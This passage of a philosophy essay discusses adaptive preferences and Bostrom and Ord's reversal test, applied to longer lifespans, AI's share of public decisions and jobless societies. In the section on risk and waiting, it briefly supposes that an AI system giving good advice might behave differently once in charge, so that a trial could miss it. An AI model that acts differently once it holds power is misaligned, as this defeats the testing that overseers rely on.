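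This resembles Colburn's test, since both depend on what the person thinks after reflection. But the adaptation that shaped a person's preference can also affect how they reflect on it. A woman who has learned to expect little may sincerely approve of expecting little, and Sen would give that approval no more weight than her original preference.

The philosopher Harriet Baber has defended deprived people's preferences in another way since 2007. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that critics confuse preferences with desires, by which they mean felt cravings. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which a person would act on if she had the relevant information and both were available. So a person can prefer something she does not desire, or even something she has never heard of. For example, a student who picks Spanish may prefer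 Sanskrit if she would have chosen it had she known it existed.

On this definition the fox never stopped preferring the grapes, because he would have jumped for them the moment they came within reach. Baber ranks his outcomes as follows:

1. He gets the grapes and feels no frustration.
2. He goes without them and feels no frustration.
3. He goes without them and feels frustrated.

Since the fox can't get the grapes, he does well to settle for the second-best outcome by losing his craving, but he would still be better off with the grapes. The same ranking fits Jayamma, a woman Nussbaum describes, who hauled bricks at a kiln for less pay than men got for lighter work, and did not protest. Nussbaum suggests that she lacked a sense of being wronged. Baber replies that Jayamma saw what happened to other women in her position, concluded correctly that protest would get her nowhere, and would readily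 have taken a better job. Baber also points out that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what rights she thought she had.

Nussbaum thinks the government programme challenged the preferences of the women of Andhra Pradesh, while Baber thinks the women had preferred clean water all along and only needed to learn that they could get it. Both interpretations fit the fact that the women began to protest. Nussbaum and Baber would both supply the water, but they disagree about the women, because Baber thinks there was nothing wrong with them.

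I find Baber persuasive about Jayamma, but less so about cases in which nobody knows what the person would choose. We can be fairly sure that someone without clean water would choose to have it. But if Ruth says she does not want centuries of life, someone could use Baber's definition to insist that she secretly prefers them, and nothing Ruth said would count against that claim. Baber accepts that some cases of adaptive preference are genuine, but thinks they are less common than the literature suggests.

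Elizabeth Barnes raised a related worry in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say they are content with their bodies and would not want to be non-disabled. Others often dismiss this as adaptation, but Barnes argues that they can do so only by assuming that disability makes a person worse off, which is the point in dispute. The same objection applies to anyone who thinks longer lives are obviously better and concludes that Ruth must have adapted. That person needs an argument that longer lives are better which does not depend on discounting the people who disagree.

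Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He accepts that preferences adapt but denies that this matters in itself. If an adaptive preference deserves less weight than others, some other defect must explain why, and any preference with that defect would deserve less weight too, whatever its history. On this view, the pollster could stop asking whether Ruth's answer is adaptive and ask directly whether Ruth is misinformed or has failed to think about it. I suspect Dorsey is right that the label adds little once the pollster knows those things. Until then, though, knowing that an option has always been closed gives her a reason to look for such a defect.

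Ordinary people do not treat the label "adaptive" as a mark of irrationality either. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey study in experimental philosophy, asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted to her situation, but tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Setting the story in another culture made no difference. Public opinion can't settle what counts as a good reason to discount a preference, but a panel that discounts people's answers as "adaptive" should not expect those people to accept the word as a neutral description.

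### Applying the accounts to a life of several centuries

Ruth and Tom both say they would not want to live for several centuries. The table shows whether each criterion classifies their preferences as adaptive. It omits Barnes and Dorsey because neither offers such a criterion.

| Account | What one would need to find out | Ruth, who never noticed the change | Tom, who trained himself |
|---|---|---|---|
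| Elster | Whether the lack of the option changed the preference without the person noticing or intending it | Adaptive | Not adaptive |
| Colburn | Whether the influence could work only while hidden from the person | Adaptive if her view depends on not seeing its cause | Not adaptive |
| Sen | Whether the person is deprived, judged by something other than satisfaction | Her contentment does not settle it | His contentment does not settle it |
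| Nussbaum | Whether the preference conflicts with a central human good | No conflict, if a life of normal length is enough | The same |
| Khader | Whether it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions and likely to change in better ones | Not adaptive, if eighty years allow basic flourishing | The same |
| Bruckner | Whether the person endorses it on reflection | Unknown until she reflects on it | Rational, since he endorsed it from the start |
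| Baber | What the person would choose if informed and able to have it | If she would take the centuries, she prefers them already | The same |

Elster and Colburn distinguish Ruth's case from Tom's, while Nussbaum and Khader treat them alike. More facts about Ruth's childhood would not resolve the disagreement, because Nussbaum and Khader consider her childhood irrelevant. Someone judging her answer must first decide whether they are worried that she has not made up her own mind, in which case her history matters, or that she will lose something valuable, in which case they need an account of what she would lose.

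Nussbaum's verdict could also change if people lived longer. Her list includes being able to live to the end of a life of normal length, and several centuries is far longer than that, so Ruth now resembles the child who gave up wanting to fly. But if treatments let most people live to 300, eighty would be an early death. If Ruth still wanted to die at eighty, her preference would then seem to conflict with a central good, even though she had not changed her mind. Khader's verdict might change in the same way if people came to see a longer life as part of basic flourishing.

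### When everyone is in the deprived group

In all the classic cases, someone else was better off at the same time. An observer can compare the widows of Singur with the widowers. Men at Jayamma's kiln earned more than she did. The women of Andhra Pradesh lacked the clean water that people elsewhere had, so a government programme could tell them about it. With these comparisons, an observer can call the women deprived and find out what people in better conditions want.

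No such comparison is possible for a life of several centuries. If people after AGI could live that long, everyone now alive would be in the deprived group, including philosophers, pollsters and the richest people. The comparison is also impossible for any other feature of an AI future that nobody has yet experienced, such as a society where no one needs to work.

This removes evidence that several of the accounts rely on. A researcher using Elster's criterion would like to compare people who have the option with people who don't, but can only compare people with different beliefs about whether they will ever have it. Sen could compare the number of missing women in India with the number of women alive in Africa, but there is no long-lived population to compare with ours. Khader's third condition concerns what a person would think after experiencing better conditions, and Ruth can't try out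 an extra century of life. Baber's Jayamma worked out her prospects by looking at women like herself, and Ruth can do the same, but everyone she looks at will die at about the age she expects to.

The standard of a normal life has the same limitation. People based it on how long human beings live, so it may itself be adapted to what was possible. In a society where few people reached fifty, a philosopher listing the central goods might have thought fifty years a reasonable lifespan, and we set the figure higher because we live longer.

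A limit can be harmful even if everyone shares it. Before the 1840s, surgeons had no effective general anaesthetic. Their patients were no worse off than other people who needed an operation, but they suffered terribly and would have been better off with anaesthesia. We can know this without comparing them with anyone else, because pain is bad for the person who feels it. A shorter life is harder to judge. Ruth would miss whatever the extra centuries contained, but the child who can't fly also misses something, and nobody calls him deprived. Her shorter life causes her no pain, and people disagree about whether what she would miss is worth having.

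One common complaint about the concept of adaptive preferences is weaker when no group is better off. Lemay discusses the philosopher Uma Narayan's criticism that Western feminists exaggerate the constraints on women in other cultures and overlook the constraints on themselves. That criticism could apply to a well-off visitor who tells a poor woman that her preferences are distorted. It applies less to someone who tells Ruth that she has adapted to a short life, because that person's life is short too.

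But the man who disagrees with Ruth is no better placed to judge than she is, since neither of them has lived for several centuries. If he longs to, he may be making the opposite mistake and overvaluing what he can't have. Sjåstad and his co-authors tested whether failure makes a goal seem worse, as in the fable of the fox and the grapes, or better, as in the proverb about greener grass. In their experiments it made the goal seem worse, but those experiments were about test scores.

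The nearest substitutes are people who have had a little more of the thing in question than others. A pollster could ask healthy ninety-five-year-olds whether they are glad to have had the years since eighty, and whether they expected to be. If most had thought at fifty that eighty would be enough, and had since changed their minds, Ruth would have some reason to doubt her own answer, though more so about living to ninety-five than about living to 300.

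## Running the reversal test on views of AI futures

Ruth doesn't want to live for several centuries, but she doesn't want to die at sixty either. She thinks the right length for a life is about eighty years, which is roughly what people in rich countries already get. Without knowing anything about her childhood, a pollster can notice that coincidence and ask her to explain it.

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, built a check for status quo bias on coincidences of this kind. They were writing about drugs and gene therapies that might improve human beings, not about AI, but their check works on anything that can be higher or lower by degrees, which they call a continuous parameter. It has five steps:

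1. Name the parameter that a proposal would change.
2. Ask someone who thinks the change would be bad whether the opposite change would be good.
3. If she says yes, stop there. She wants a different change, so she is not simply defending the present.
4. If she thinks both changes would be bad, ask her why the present value should be better than the values on either side of it.
5. If she has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

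The blog Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit. People who reject both 70 and 50 have to explain why 60 is best. Normally only the person proposing a change has to argue for it, but under the reversal test its opponents have to defend their position too. They may well succeed, for example by showing that the bends are safe at 60 but not at 70, and that 50 would make journeys longer and hardly any safer.

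If they fail, there is reason to suspect bias, but not proof of it. The failure also concerns only their view of the consequences. Someone may think it wrong for a machine to send people to prison, however good its sentencing is. Bostrom and Ord mostly set such objections aside.

### Why the present value is unlikely to be the best one

A setting is a local optimum if it is better than the settings on either side of it. Suppose a dial has 101 settings, three of which are local optima. If the dial reached its present setting at random, the probability that this setting is a local optimum is about 3%. Someone who says that a small turn either way would make things worse is claiming that the dial is at one of those three settings, so it is fair to ask why she thinks so.

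The odds are very different if someone set the dial by trial and error. Suppose an engineer kept trying neighboring settings and moved whenever she found a better one. She would stop only at a local optimum, so anyone who opposed a further small turn would be right. (One of the other two optima might be much better, but she would never find it by small turns.) How suspicious we should be therefore depends on how the parameter got its present value. Evolution or long custom may have tuned it in a similar way, and the next section examines this and other replies to the test.

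### Intelligence and the poisoned water

The main example in Bostrom and Ord's paper is a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Critics had warned that more intelligent people might get bored more easily, compete harder and invent more dangerous weapons, or that the rich would get the treatment first. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to make people less intelligent by an equally safe method. Almost nobody thinks so, and people generally avoid swallowing lead paint, which can lower intelligence.

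The critics' reasons do not explain why raising and lowering intelligence would both be bad. If more intelligence is bad because it leads to deadlier weapons, then a little less should be good in that respect. A critic who opposes that too must think that lower intelligence would do harm in other ways, such as by leading to fewer cures for diseases. She then has a reason against each change, but she still has to explain why those reasons balance at the level people have now.

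She could reply that the present level is not the best one, but that changing it would be too disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly to deal with this reply. In their story, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, lowering average intelligence from, say, 100 to 90. People return to 100 by taking a new gene therapy that permanently adds 10 points. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will raise average intelligence to 110. Should people poison the water again, or have brain surgery, to stay at 100?

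Preventing the rise would be absurd, so people should let it happen. The population would then have both clean water and the therapy, and would be at 110, the same level it would have reached if people had taken the therapy without any poisoning. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for taking the therapy now.

The argument depends on two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the present value, here 100, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. People have to intervene to stay at 100 when the poison arrives, and they would have to intervene again when it goes, which most of us would not do. Someone who thought 100 was the best level would want to intervene both times, so a person who would intervene only the first time was not defending 100 because it is best. Her choice not to intervene the second time also takes account of disruption and risk, so she can't easily cite these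 as her reason for refusing the therapy today.

I think the story makes the second answer a little too easy, because poisoning a reservoir and operating on healthy brains are horrible whatever the purpose. The question would be fairer if people could return to 100 by stopping a pill. Many would presumably keep taking it, but the pollster would learn more from their answer.

The reversal test does not always favour change, as Bostrom and Ord show with an example about height. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and no obvious benefit would make up for it. People might therefore take growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, then stop taking it once the cause of the fall had gone. They would have a good reason to keep the present height in both cases.

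### Healthy lifespan

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government in the early 2000s, came close to running the reversal test on lifespan. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, it wondered whether too long a life might be worth less because its end would be "out of sight and mind". If so, it added, people might already live too long and should perhaps give back some of the years gained over the past century. But it said it would not favour doing so and did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord object that it then dropped the subject. If the Council thought that both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should have explained why.

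One of its members, the political philosopher Michael Sandel, had already asked for that reason. According to Reason's *You Shouldn't Live So Long*, he asked at a panel discussion whether the conditions for human virtue were just about right at an average lifespan of 78 years. He also asked whether the suggestion was that they had been better a century earlier, when the average was 48.

The Council had a better answer than this exchange suggests, because it treated average and maximum lifespan differently. Schaub (2004) points out that it heartily approved of two of the three ways of lengthening life. It welcomed the rise in average lifespan from 48 to 78, which came from preventing deaths among infants, the young and the middle-aged. Its doubts were about slowing ageing itself, which would let people live longer than anyone has lived before. The Council therefore showed no attachment to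 the present average, but it still had to explain why the present maximum should be best, since it doubted an increase without wanting a decrease.

The Council had considered some possible explanations. People now live long enough to know their grandchildren, and approaching death gives them a reason to get on with things and make way for the young. Knowing one's grandchildren explains why forty years would be too few, but not why a hundred would be too many. Urgency counts against a hundred years, but also in favour of sixty. To defend the present maximum, someone would have to show that the two considerations balance there, and it is hard to see what evidence could do so.

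LessWrong's entry on the reversal test uses overpopulation as an example. Someone who opposes longer lives because the planet is too crowded should see at least some advantage in shorter ones. If she sees none, crowding is probably not why she opposes longer lives.

There is also a double reversal for lifespan. Suppose that something in the environment is about to make everyone age faster, and doctors slow ageing by just enough to keep people healthy until eighty. Later the hazard disappears, and people can expect to live to a hundred. Bostrom and Ord ask whether anyone would then want to preserve the hazard, or take up heavy smoking, in order to go on dying at eighty. A pollster could put a milder question to Ruth: "You have taken a daily pill for thirty years to protect you from the hazard. It is now gone. Would you stop taking the pill?" If she would stop, her preference for eighty years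 does not depend on eighty being what happens by default. If she would carry on, she seems to want the extra twenty years after all. (Bostrom and Ord are mainly concerned with what is good overall, but they allow the test for a person's own choices.)

A thought experiment in Reason (2004) changes what counts as normal. Suppose researchers discovered that people live only about seventy years because a germ infects every human being in the womb and slowly wears down the immune system. A vaccine would let them live to 140. Someone who would welcome the vaccine but refuse a drug against ageing that added the same number of years has to explain the difference. It can't be the length of life or its consequences, such as boredom or crowding.

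### The share of public decisions left to AI

Suppose AI systems now make 5% of the decisions in a country's courts, ministries and public agencies, and a voter called Marta opposes raising the share to 10%. As in the earlier question about the end state, she accepts that the systems are safe, fair and competent. The pollster asks her whether 2% would be better.

If Marta says yes, she passes the test. The closest precedent in Bostrom and Ord's paper is parents' control over what their children will be like. Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it would increase that control, but he also seems to think parents already have too much, so his view may well pass. Similarly, many Americans probably think there is already too much AI, judging by the Rutgers survey. They may be wrong, but status quo bias would not explain why they want less AI than there is now.

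If Marta rejects both 10% and 2%, she has to explain why 5% is better than either. That will be difficult if the share was 1% three years ago and has been rising ever since, because the best share would have to be the one in place at the time of the poll. She could reply that officials have been acting like the engineer with the dial, handing over one kind of decision at a time and taking it back when the results were poor, which the pollster can check.

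In many areas the present share is zero, and the test can't be applied because there is no lower share to ask about. AI decides none of the country's murder trials, for example, so nobody can ask Marta whether it should decide fewer. It also wouldn't be a strange coincidence if zero were best, because the best amount of something is often none, as with arsenic in bread. This severely limits the test for AI futures, since many of them would give AI powers it doesn't have anywhere today. One example is the proposal in the Rasmussen poll to let an AI system control most public policy.

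A double reversal might seem to avoid this problem, because it asks about restoring something that people have lost. In one example, a disease that doctors can't treat slowly damages the judgment of ministers, judges and officials. The government gives them AI advice that keeps public decisions exactly as good as before. Twenty years later, doctors find a cure. With healthy minds and the advice, officials would now make better decisions than ever. Should the government switch off the advice to return decisions to their old standard?

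Most people would presumably say no. If so, Bostrom and Ord's reasoning gives a strong case for offering AI advice to healthy officials today, and as long as it is only advice, I find that convincing. But Marta objected to letting AI make more of the decisions, and the story does not address that objection. The therapy in the poisoned-water case restores exactly what the poison took away, whereas the AI restores the quality of decisions but also changes who makes them. An official whose judgment is failing can't tell good advice from bad, so he has to follow it. By the time the cure arrives, AI may in effect be making 60% of the decisions instead of 5%.

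Marta can therefore accept the AI during the illness and want it switched off after the cure without being inconsistent. She might think that people should govern themselves and that only a disaster justifies giving this up for a while. Citizens who grant a government emergency powers in wartime often want those powers withdrawn when the war ends, and this isn't usually considered status quo bias. To find out what Marta cares about, the pollster should ask about two versions of the period after the cure, one in which officials read the AI's advice and often reject it, and one in which they must follow it. If she would keep the advice only in the first version, she objects to rule by AI, not to better decisions.

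The pollster could also apply the double reversal to the share of decisions itself. Suppose a computer fault is about to cut AI's share from 5% to 2%, and the government installs extra systems to keep it at 5%. When engineers repair the fault, the share will rise to 8% unless someone removes the extra systems. If Marta would install them and later leave them running, she seems to favour 8%.

But suppose that a staff shortage is about to push the share of decisions left to AI from 5% to 8%, and the government keeps it at 5% by bringing back retired officials. When the shortage ends, the share will fall to 2% unless the officials leave. If Marta would let them stay, she seems to favour 2% as well. Both of her answers could be right only if 5% were worse than the values on either side of it, which would be as odd a coincidence as 5% being a local optimum. A likelier explanation is that Marta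 dislikes undoing existing arrangements. One scenario is enough when the question is about intelligence, because hardly anybody would act to prevent a natural rise, but a pollster asking about AI's share of decisions should present both.

### Large changes

Most AI futures that people argue about are very different from the present. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test tends to give a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large. A wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one, so the claim that it contains one is not very surprising.

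Suppose the dial stands at 50, and someone rejects both a jump to 30 and a jump to 70. She need not believe that 50 is a local optimum, because the best setting might be 57. If the three local optima are scattered at random, the chance that at least one lies between 30 and 70 is about 80%. Similarly, a person who rejects both forty years of life and three hundred may think that ninety-five would be ideal, so she doesn't have to explain why the current lifespan would happen to be optimal.

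A pollster can partly get around this by asking about small steps. Would Ruth like five more healthy years than she expects to have? If so, would she like another five once she had them? Suppose she stops at 110. Nobody expects to live that long now, so attachment to the present can't be her whole reason for stopping there. Or she may accept every step up to 300 but refuse a 300-year life offered all at once. Her answers then conflict, but they don't show which of them is mistaken. She may be rejecting the total because it is unfamiliar, or she may have overlooked small losses at each step that add up to a large one.

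In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom describes a similar pattern in his own field. He says that the present world without childhood leukaemia seems simply better, but that if one keeps adding improvements, the result at some point stops being attractive. He compares this to plastic surgery, which can remove a wart but can also go too far. He suggests that people's goals and their ideas of themselves depend on where they are now, so a very different life can seem like somebody else's. That may be a bias, but if Ruth would have to give up everything she now cares about to enjoy her third century, she also has a reason, as she is today, not to want it.

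### Changes that lie on no single scale

Some AI futures differ from the present in too many ways to have an opposite. Bostrom (2024), for example, asks in *Deep Utopia* what life would be like if people developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and no longer needed human labour. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Bostrom contrasts this with "shallow" utopias, such as one in which scarcity remains but the government shares resources fairly. The reversal test suits a shallow utopia much better, since a pollster can ask whether the government should share resources a little more or a little less equally.

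Splitting a large change into separate parameters helps only if the parameters do not affect one another. A man might welcome another century of life if he could keep working as a carpenter, and he might welcome a few years without work at the end of a normal life. He could still dread a century without work. Testing each change separately would miss his good objection to the two together.

Perhaps for these reasons, no published work seems to apply either test to an AI future. Bostrom does not appear to apply his own test in *Deep Utopia*. Clarke (2020) notes in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that many philosophers have used the simple test to argue that a preference for the present is biased, though he thinks it is useful in fewer cases than its inventors do. When he wrote, philosophers seemed not to have used the double reversal test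 in any published work.

Even where a scale exists, the choice of scale can decide the result. Suppose someone opposes longer lives because society would grow old and set in its ways. If the parameter is lifespan, she rejects both an increase and a decrease, so she is suspected of status quo bias. But she may well think that a younger society would be better than today's, in which case she passes the test when the parameter is the average age of the population. The pollster should start with the scale her stated reason concerns. He can then ask how she would feel about longer lives if the population stayed young, perhaps because people had more children. If she is still opposed, she needs another reason.

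When a change can't be measured on a scale, a pollster can ask people to imagine that they already live in the proposed world, and then ask whether they would leave it. The EA Forum's article on the reversal test treats this as a separate method. Someone wondering whether to move to another city, for example, imagines that she already lives there and asks herself whether she would move to the city where she actually lives. Most people say they would not plug into the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give them any experiences they liked but cut them off from reality. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each proposed asking whether people would unplug if they had been in the machine all along. Bayesian Investor's 2024 review of *Deep Utopia* quotes a footnote in which Bostrom uses an outsider's view for a similar purpose. He imagines an advanced civilisation that arrives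 on Earth and insists above all on preserving its ecosystem, including the predators.

For a society without paid work, the question could be: "You and everyone you know grew up with a good income and no need for a job. Would you vote to change to a system in which most people had to work for a living?" If Marta rejects a jobless society from where she stands now, and would also reject paid work if she had grown up without it, her starting point is influencing at least one of her answers. She might be biased in both, but she might also be right both times, because in each case she would be giving up friendships, skills and plans built around the life she already had.

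## When favouring the present is justified

Marta opposes giving AI either a larger or a smaller share of public decisions than its current 5%, and she can't explain why 5% should be the best share. Under the reversal test, it is reasonable to suspect her of status quo bias. But she may believe that 8% would be better and still have a good reason to stay at 5%, at least for a few more years.

Bostrom and Ord consider four objections to their intelligence treatment. Evolution may already have found the best level of intelligence, changing it may be too burdensome or too risky, and people may gain nothing by becoming somebody else. They reject all four in the case of the treatment, but some are stronger when the change is an AI future.

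### Evolution and custom

Bostrom and Ord accept that natural selection has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body, but they don't accept the same claim about intelligence. Our ancestors lived in different conditions, in which a craving for sugar helped them survive and a large brain used energy they could not easily replace. Evolution may also never have reached the best level of intelligence, and it favours traits that lead to more descendants, which don't always make life go well.

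Most features of an AI future, such as working hours, are not biological. The nearest equivalent to evolution is long custom, since people try out arrangements and tend to keep those that work. Custom is a weak reason to think that the present amount of paid work is best, because the same doubts apply to it. Our customs about work developed when goods existed only if people made them, and AI that made goods would remove that condition. Some customs also last because they suit powerful people. Evolution is a better guide to what people will go on needing. If human beings evolved to need company and a sense of being useful, they will still need both in a society without jobs.

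In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends status quo bias itself, arguing that such inborn inclinations probably still have some adaptive value. That may be true, since caution is sensible when nobody understands a change. But an inclination can outlast its usefulness, as a sweet tooth can. A general distrust of change can justify examining a particular change more closely, but it can't show that the change is bad.

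### The cost of getting there

The United States might be better off with metric units, but the cost of switching could exceed the gain. Bostrom and Ord use this example to show that someone can defend keeping things as they are without thinking they are best. They doubt that the same defence works against a treatment that raises intelligence. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, for example, but they would do this only once, and the benefits would be permanent.

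An AI future could bring much greater losses, and the people who bore them might not be the ones who benefited. Suppose that moving to a society without paid work makes people worse off by 20 points a year for ten years, and better off by 5 points a year from then on. Making up the loss would take another forty years, so a carpenter who is 55 when the change begins would have to live to 105 to break even. He can reasonably vote against the change while agreeing that his grandchildren would be better off.

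*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) describes a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any expense or disruption. The genie will reverse the road signs, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. This suggests a way to check whether the carpenter opposes a jobless society because of the transition to it. A pollster could ask him to imagine waking up in a jobless society where everyone had already settled in. If he would be happy to stay, he was objecting to the transition.

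### Risk and the value of waiting

People who oppose a change often say that nobody knows what it would lead to. Bostrom and Ord reply that the results could also be much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Greater intelligence might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

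Much of this applies to AI, which might also bring unforeseen benefits and help prevent disasters. But the comparison is between making a change and not making it, and a third option is often to wait and find out more. Waiting is especially valuable when a mistake would be permanent.

Suppose a government is considering letting an AI system control most public policy. There is a 90% chance that the result will be 10 points better than the present, and a 10% chance that it will be 100 points worse and nobody will be able to undo it. The government can first run a trial that is certain to reveal the bad case, but the trial would reduce the value of either outcome by 1 point.

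| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never go ahead | Nothing changes | 0 |
| Go ahead now | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) | −1 |
| Run the trial, then go ahead unless it reveals the bad case | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 | 8 |

Someone who prefers the present until the trial is over is making the best choice available. She need not be biased, and she still values the end state at 10 points more than the present if it goes well.

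Waiting can be the best option even if going ahead has a positive expected value. If the chance of the bad case is only 5%, going ahead now is worth 4.5 points, but running the trial first is worth 8.5. The government should therefore wait, even though the expected gains from going ahead are larger than the expected losses, which by Bostrom and Ord's standard means that uncertainty gives no reason to hold back.

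The case for running the trial first depends on the mistake being permanent. If the government could reverse a bad outcome after losing 10 points instead of 100, going ahead now would be worth 8 points, the same as running the trial. The case also depends on how many bad outcomes the trial would catch. If it caught only half of them, running it would be worth 3 points, and if it caught one in five, running it would be no better than never going ahead. An AI system that gave good advice might behave differently once it was in charge, so a real trial could miss many bad cases.

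Waiting can also do permanent harm. If a treatment against ageing works, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a five-year trial. The case for delay is therefore weaker for a medicine than for government by AI, especially since a dying patient can accept the risk for herself, while a government would accept it for everyone.

Caution can turn into bias when no evidence is ever enough. If a perfectly reliable trial finds nothing wrong, a second trial loses another point and reveals nothing new. Pollsters should ask people in advance what result would change their minds. Someone who can't name one may oppose the end state itself, or may simply be attached to the present.

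The double reversal test is meant to allow for risk, but it does so less convincingly in the case of the officials who came to rely on AI advice during their illness. By the time doctors find a cure, the officials have twenty years of experience with the advice, which nobody has today. They could be right to keep using it then even if adopting it now would be too risky.

### Benefits to particular people

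Some philosophers hold that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this person-affecting view, creating happier people is not in itself a reason to make a change. There may also be no reason for existing people to change so much that they are no longer the same people. Bostrom and Ord reply that small or moderate gains in intelligence would still benefit the people who received them. Even large changes need not be bad for someone, since children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

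A change to the whole of society would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so in a century or so almost everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, the benefits to these people would not count in favour of the change. That strengthens the carpenter's case, because the people who would lose from the transition already exist.

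But the same view can also favour speed, because people who would die waiting for a treatment exist now too. The comparison with children is less reassuring for Ruth, because a child has few settled plans and friendships to lose.

### Keeping what is valuable

None of the four answers gives something extra weight for already existing. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we often should. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

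*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) discusses the example of Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the statue were made of a unique material, and Michelangelo could break it up to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he should not, because the *David* matters as the particular thing it is and not just for the amount of beauty it contains. People also value things for their personal connection to them. For example, a bride may keep her wedding dress even if she could exchange it for a finer one.

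This bias has limits. Pugh and colleagues explain that a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, though we should still regret the loss. In an earlier version of the essay, Cohen declined to say how much weight the bias should have in practice. Harry (2007) partly disagrees with him on this point in *The Truth in Conservatism*.

Nebel uses this idea to answer the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can argue that either change would damage something valuable, such as an existing way of life. Her preference for the current level is then no coincidence, because she would have had the same reason to keep a different level if people had already been living well at it. But the benefits of a change may outweigh this reason. If any change in how the courts work would do 3 points of damage to valuable practices, a reform that otherwise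 gains 2 points is not worthwhile, but one that gains 8 is. Nebel therefore calls this answer only a partial rescue.

Nebel still counts this as status quo bias. He uses the term for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and he argues that this tendency is sometimes rational. Bostrom and Ord would not call a preference a bias if it had a good reason of this kind behind it.

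The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle merely turns a known bias into a theory. If so, the principle's appeal is poor evidence for it. Nebel's example of Job is harder to dismiss. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived, and it would be strange to call this a bias. However, the example is about a parent's love, and few people feel a similar attachment to the average level of intelligence.

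Other philosophers doubt that existence itself is what matters. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, describes Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter named Jill, who cares about particular works of art and not about how much art the world contains. She might still destroy one of her paintings to make a new one, so caring about particular things need not mean favouring existing ones. Pugh and colleagues suggest that history explains much of our reluctance to lose the *David*, since we would mind much less if Michelangelo had just finished the *Eve* and wanted to reuse its material for something better. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), a defender of maximizing value can accommodate such cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value.

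Quigley instead justifies the bias by appealing to attachment. Losing something we are attached to is painful, and a person who always looks for improvements may be less happy than one who is content with what she has. If this is right, the carpenter has a stronger reason to keep his trade than his grandson, who has never practised it.

### What deserves protection

On Cohen's view, only valuable things deserve this protection. Paid work as a whole is a mixture of good and bad, so anyone who defends it in this way has to identify something valuable that would be lost, perhaps a workshop where older carpenters train younger ones, and explain why it could not continue without paid work. People might go on making furniture together if none of them needed the money, but fewer apprentices might put up with the dull early years.

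Nebel says that in cases of injustice or harm, the status quo preserves something bad, so the principle does not support it. It therefore gives no reason to keep the rule at Jayamma's kiln that men earned more for lighter work, however old that rule is.

Cohen complicates this in a remark quoted by Pugh and colleagues. He says he would not want to eliminate all of our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. Someone could likewise defend the kiln by saying that the women's friendships grew out of sharing a hard life. But the women could keep their friendships and receive equal pay. Before accepting a bad feature as part of a valuable whole, a panel should check whether the two are inseparable, and whether the people who suffer from the bad feature want to keep the whole.

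The principle would also give Marta a reason to stay in whichever society she grew up in, whether or not it had paid work. Nebel argues that preferences can depend on the starting point in this way without being inconsistent. But Marta's reason would not show which society was better for someone who had never lived in either. It affects how much better an AI future would have to be to justify the change.

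This kind of reason also differs from sour grapes. The fox would lose nothing valuable by eating the grapes, so he can't defend his opinion of them by saying he wants to preserve what he has.

### Objections to the test itself

Clarke argues that people can meet the test's burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked. Clarke also argues, rightly, that they need to define this burden more clearly. Bostrom and Ord ask people to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position, but they also accept answers based on transition costs, which do not show this. It would be fairer to ask for a good reason to keep the parameter as it is. Clarke's other claim, that the test applies more narrowly than Bostrom and Ord think, is certainly true of AI futures, though a pollster can still use the test on small changes.

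In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to a style of ethics that starts from imagined technologies. Writers begin with "if" and soon treat the possibility as something that demands action now. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann thinks it does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. He adds that ethical attention is scarce and should go to technologies that are already changing people's lives.

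The objection has less force for AI, which many people already use, than it had for the brain implants people were discussing in 2007. A pollster can also use an imagined future to find out what someone values without predicting that future. But the warning is still useful, because if Marta says she would accept more decisions by a safe, fair and competent AI system, it doesn't follow that she should accept more decisions by the systems that exist now.

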